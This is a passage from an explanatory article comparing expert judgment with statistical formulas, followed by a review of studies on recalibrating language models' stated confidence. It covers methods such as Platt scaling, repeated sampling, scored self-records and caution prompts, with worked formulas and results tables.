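Clinicians object that a formula can leave out a rare but decisive fact. In Meehl's example, a table predicts that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema this Friday because he goes on 90% of Fridays. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can predict better.

Meehl accepted this, but wanted to count how often clinicians were right to make such exceptions. Overriding a rule's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden predictions would have been wrong. If a rule is right 80% of the time and a clinician overrides it in 100 typical cases, 80 right predictions become wrong and 20 wrong ones become right. Clinicians therefore have to be very good at spotting exceptions. In the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, C, the measure of extra insight in Goldberg's equation, is usually zero or very small.

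Few individual experts did well enough to support a university vice-president's objection that Dawes's research proved only "that you used poor judges". Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat the equal-weight formula, and none beat the best fitted one. In a study of bankruptcy, 43 loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 companies would fail within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average, while a rule using only the ratio of assets to liabilities was right 80% of the time. Nine officers beat the rule and three tied it. Dawes chose that ratio after the outcomes were known, though, so some of its success may have been luck.

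Critics also point out that the differences are often small. One dean dismissed a formula whose predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with outcomes, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in outcomes and the committee for 4%, and that nobody had shown that the remaining 84% could be predicted. Even when the two predict equally well, the formula can be the better choice because it costs much less than a committee.

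The strongest defence of experts is that they supply the data that the formulas use. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. Someone without the doctors' training couldn't have produced that data. Dawes concludes that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it.

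### Why did practice change so little?

By 1979 Dawes knew of only four universities that used a formula to select applicants, and they used it only for a first screening. A veterans' hospital in Michigan tried Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis but abandoned it because it made obvious errors, without considering how many errors its clinicians made.

Experiments have since found the same reaction among a wider public. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

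Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. People estimated things like a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice. They adjusted their estimates more towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate.

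The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may trust an algorithm until they see it fail, much as they trust a confident witness until they learn of an error. Chatbot users often don't find out that an answer was wrong, so their initial trust may last.

Some reluctance to use formulas is reasonable. Recht notes that formulas go out of date as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades without revision. He also notes that professionals who constantly defer to software can lose their skills.

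### Machine learning and expert judgment

Machine learning can find more complicated patterns than a formula that adds up a few facts. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on bail decisions in New York City, where judges must predict what defendants will do if released before trial. In a simulation, following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody could observe.

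Giving experts a good model's predictions does not guarantee better decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

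*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. People therefore need to know when to overrule the AI, as in the broken-leg problem.

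### What can we infer about expert roles?

None of these studies compares prompts. The experts had real knowledge, which an expert role does not supply, and the formulas did better because they combined facts differently. The studies usually measure performance by correlation, which is a poor test of overconfidence because, like discrimination, it stays the same when every forecast rises by the same amount. A method could therefore do best in every comparison and still be badly calibrated.

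The findings about consistency are easier to apply, because language models are inconsistent too. Averaging several of a model's forecasts should remove some of this variation, as averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments did, although it can't correct a mistake that all the forecasts share. The prompt "You are an experienced parole officer" doesn't specify how much weight to give a previous conviction. A user could instead have the model extract the relevant facts and let a fixed rule combine them, much as the *ALLMTS* triage system relied on a nurses' guideline.

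Many requests to chatbots are too open-ended for a formula to answer, and Meehl himself thought such questions required expert judgment. But an answer is often either right or wrong, so a formula fitted to past answers can still correct the confidence attached to it.

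## Can a formula correct a model's confidence better than a role can?

Recalibration changes the confidence attached to a model's answers but not the answers themselves. It requires a record of past answers marked right or wrong. A formula with two numbers fitted to that record usually removes most of a model's expected calibration error. An expert role has no comparable effect, because "You are a world-class physicist" contains no information about whether the model is right 50% or 90% of the time. But the formula can't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

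### Fitting a curve to past answers

Suppose a clinic wants to know how often a chatbot's answers are right when its stated confidence is 95%. The staff give it a few hundred questions with known answers, using the same prompt they plan to use later. They record each stated confidence and whether the answer was right, then fit a curve that converts stated confidence into the share of answers that were right. They use this curve to correct the stated confidence of each new answer.

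The usual curve works on odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its logit is the natural logarithm of those odds. If p is the stated confidence and p′ the corrected one, then:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

A computer finds the values of a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely, by maximising this sum over the past answers:

Σ [yᵢ ln p′ᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − p′ᵢ)]

When a = 0 and b = 0.5, the formula halves the logit of the stated confidence. A stated confidence of 95% has odds of 19 to 1 and a logit of 2.94. Half of that is 1.47, which corresponds to odds of about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. With the same values, 80% becomes 67% and 50% stays at 50%. A value of b below 1 pulls confidence towards 50%, while changing a shifts all confidences up or down. With a = −1 and b still at 0.5, a stated 95% would become 62%.

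Statisticians call this Platt scaling. A simpler version, temperature scaling, fixes a at 0. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that temperature scaling can't work for a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, because it never moves a stated confidence across 50%. Gemma3-1B was such a model. It got 25.5% of a set of school science questions right, and its ECE was 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

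### When the prompt contains a role

Suppose the curve with a = 0 and b = 0.5 is correct for a model with no role. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% are then right 75% of the time. Suppose also that an expert role doubles the odds implied by the model's stated confidence but doesn't change its answers. The stated confidence for those answers rises to 95%, which the old curve corrects to 81%, six points too high. A curve fitted to answers given under the role has a = −0.35 and the same b, and it corrects 95% to 75%.

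Fitting a new recalibration curve can undo any shift in confidence that keeps the answers in the same order. If an expert role causes only this kind of shift, recalibrating with the role still in the prompt removes the harm to calibration.

A role could also make a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. With no role, it gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, 54 of them right, and 40% to the other 40, 16 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.79. With the role, it gives 95% to all 100 answers. A curve can turn 95% into 70%, which brings the ECE back to zero, but the Brier score is then 0.21 and the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance.

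Shen proves that any strictly increasing curve leaves the AUROC unchanged. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever b is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task that Shen tested. A role might destroy the order of the answers by pushing their confidence to the top of the scale. If answers that would have had 85%, 90% and 95% confidence all get 100%, no curve can separate them again.

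Researchers who report only ECE therefore can't tell whether the role caused a correctable shift in confidence or a loss of information. They could tell by also reporting AUROC with and without the role.

Changing the prompt can also change how a model's answers rank by confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that came before them. When they replaced a bare question with the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, which means the ranking changed too. Kim and Kang did not test roles, and adding one sentence may have a smaller effect. But a curve fitted under the first prompt would have been badly wrong under the second, so a curve fitted without an expert role should be checked before it is reused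 with one.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's stated confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash rate the same answers again under reworded prompts that meant the same thing. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the ratings across an 80% threshold.

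### Fitted curves and trained predictors

Shen tested Platt scaling on eleven small models and two tasks, with 200 marked answers for each combination. Average ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.06. It rose only for Qwen2.5-14B on school science, from 0.023 to 0.033, where stated confidence was already accurate. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one model, whose ECE fell from 0.322 to 0.038 on one set of questions but rose from 0.014 to 0.019 on another. Fitting the Platt scaling curve to limited data adds a little noise, which matters only when there is hardly any error to remove.

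A simple curve can even correct confidence better than changing the model's internal activity does. Zhao and colleagues compared their steering method with Platt scaling, which they fitted to half of the marked answers. For Llama-3.2-3B on one set of factual questions, steering reduced ECE from about 0.57 to 0.020, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008.

Another approach is to train a separate model to judge whether an answer is right. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained one on 32,419 marked answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Pinocchio takes the question, the answer and, if known, the names of the test and the answering model. It does not need the answering model's token probabilities. The table shows the results on 1,953 answers to new questions. Isotonic regression is a recalibration method that fits a rising step function instead of a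 smooth curve.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Recalibrated confidence had the lowest ECE, but Pinocchio had a much better Brier score and AUROC. Even after recalibration, the Brier score for stated confidence was only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always saying 50%. Isotonic regression raised the AUROC slightly because it merged neighbouring confidence levels, some of which had been in the wrong order.

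Recalibration can also improve Pinocchio's own probabilities. On four open models not included in its training, its average ECE was 0.259. A Platt curve fitted to 100 graded answers reduced this to 0.076.

Some of Pinocchio's advantage comes from the name of the test a question belongs to, which an ordinary user's question doesn't include. Without the names of the test and the model, its AUROC fell to 0.813, still far above that of stated confidence. Pinocchio also ranked right answers above wrong ones when several models had answered the same question differently, so its scores did not reflect only how hard the question was.

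Hayes and colleagues also found that removing every hedge from the answers changed the AUROC by less than 0.002, while adding extra hedges lowered it by about 0.02. An expert role that only made answers sound more assertive would therefore probably have little effect on Pinocchio's ranking. A role that changed the length or content of the answers might have more effect, but nobody appears to have tested this.

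Developers can also train the answering model to state its confidence more accurately, though most users of commercial models can't. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

### Asking the same question several times

Repeated sampling needs no marked answers, but its results vary. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on older models that were reasoning step by step. For GPT-3.5, combining five attempts raised average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73 and lowered ECE from 0.25 to 0.19. For Llama 3, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.65, but ECE got slightly worse.

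Meyer and colleagues found the opposite ranking with newer models and trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for agreement with three further attempts. All three attempts repeated the original mistake for two of Claude's eight wrong answers and four of DeepSeek's nine. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few errors, and three attempts allow only four levels of agreement.

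Sampling also did poorly on harder questions. When Hayes and colleagues drew repeated answers from Llama-3.1-8B on their difficult tests, agreement among the answers was almost useless for predicting which were right, even with more samples. The same methods worked as expected on easy questions with short answers.

### Showing a model its own record

Weather forecasters learn what their probabilities are worth by seeing what happens next. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, tried to give language models a similar experience within the prompt. A model first answers 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and states its confidence in each answer. After each one, it receives a score. If c is the stated confidence and there are four options, the scores are:

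right answer: 30 · log₂(4c)

wrong answer: 30 · log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

An answer given at 25% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns only 60 and a wrong one loses 187. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so a model scores best on average by reporting its true confidence.

The researchers then put the full record at the start of the prompt for every new question. The record includes each answer with its confidence and score, and whether the model has been overconfident so far. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step."

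They tested four models, including o3-mini and Gemma-3-27B, on academic, trivia and school mathematics questions. The averages show the effects of the record and the reasoning instruction separately.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Record and reasoning | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

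REHEARSE cut ECE by more than half, but the reasoning instruction alone accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. Much of that came from higher accuracy, which rose toward the model's confidence. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 13% to 82%. The record itself lowered ECE by 0.03 to 0.04, whether or not the model also reasoned. In o3-mini, which was already fairly well calibrated, the full method lowered ECE from 0.101 to 0.087 but reduced AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684.

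Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that awards c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. This rule is not strictly proper, although they describe it that way too. If q is the chance of being right, the expected score is (2q − 1)(c − 0.25), so a model that is more likely right than wrong would do best by always claiming maximum confidence. Yet in tests on two models, this rule's ECE was only 0.011 worse on average. The models were probably responding to the list of past errors and the remark about overconfidence, and hardly at all to the incentive.

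Fang and colleagues say the method needs no labelled calibration set, but the 50 scored questions need known answers. They did not compare the method with a curve fitted to those 50 answers, so it is unclear whether showing a model its record works better than correcting its numbers afterwards.

### Asking for caution

Telling the model to be cautious is the simplest alternative, since it adds one sentence to the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested a mild and a strong version on GPT-3.5. In the mild version, they told the model that it was making important decisions and should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence. In the strong version, they added that it should "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers".

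The mild version lowered average confidence by less than two points on each of seven sets of questions, while the strong version lowered it by 15 to 26 points. A mild instruction to be confident also lowered average confidence slightly on all seven sets, so the models did not reliably follow even the direction of a general request. The strong version worked because it specified the result. It would also lower the confidence of an underconfident model, which a fitted curve would raise.

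On one counting task, the strong instruction also improved the AUROC, which a Platt curve can't do. The full SteerConf method is meant to exploit this. It asks each question under five prompts, from very cautious to very confident, then multiplies the average confidence by two measures of agreement, one for the answers and one for the confidence ratings. Across the seven sets, this reduced GPT-4's ECE from 0.23 to 0.16. Both agreement measures are at most 1, so the result can't exceed the average of the five ratings, however accurate the model is.

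Miao and Ungar retested SteerConf on mathematics problems. It lowered ECE from 0.35 to 0.24 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it from 0.15 to 0.46 for Llama-3.1-8B. Their own method used each model's internal activity to estimate how likely the model was to be right, then steered its stated confidence to match. This brought ECE to between 0.03 and 0.11 for the same three models, but it needed answers marked right or wrong and access to the models' internals.

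An instruction can also set a threshold for answering. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage. The wording they used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases, 13 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. Ordinary software can instead apply the threshold to recalibrated confidence, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model follows the instruction.

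Other changes to a prompt can also lower a model's confidence without needing answers marked right or wrong. AFCE asks for a confidence estimate separately from the answers, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested presenting an answer as the user's. Like a request for caution, these changes don't adjust for how often the model has been wrong.

### Marked answers, new subjects and open-ended replies

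The main work in recalibration is marking answers. If a model is right about 70% of the time, 100 marked answers give its accuracy to within about nine percentage points, and 1,000 give it to within about three. The recalibration curve can't be more precise than the marked answers allow. Shen had 200 answers per task. For the answers a model kept, Shen could guarantee an error rate below 20% in only three of the 22 combinations, and below 10% in none.

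A curve can also fail when the questions change. Shen chose confidence thresholds that kept errors below 20% on school science questions, then applied them to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Rescaling confidence separately for each task nearly solved the problem for Gemma3-12B but did nothing for Llama3.1-8B, whose confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) also found that curves for mathematics questions transferred unevenly between datasets and models. A clinic that fits a curve to questions about drug doses would need marked answers to diagnostic questions before using it for diagnoses.

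Open-ended replies are harder to grade. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 short biographical claims and used Claude Sonnet 5 to check them against Wikipedia. Claude marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers checked those by hand and found that 15 were either supported or impossible to settle from the article. A curve fitted to Claude's labels would have made DeepSeek look much less reliable than it was.

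In medicine, a model can also give the right diagnosis without enough information to justify it. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested 27 ways of measuring confidence as models made open-ended diagnoses with more and more patient information. Methods based on token probabilities or repeated sampling were unstable. Ren and colleagues argue that confidence in a diagnosis should also reflect whether the patient has supplied enough information, which a record of right and wrong answers doesn't show.

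*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system for conveying corrected confidence in words. It estimates the confidence a reply expresses, recalibrates that estimate, looks up hedges that fit the corrected value, and rewrites the reply with them. An expert role could still shape the first draft, but past accuracy would determine how sure the final version sounded.
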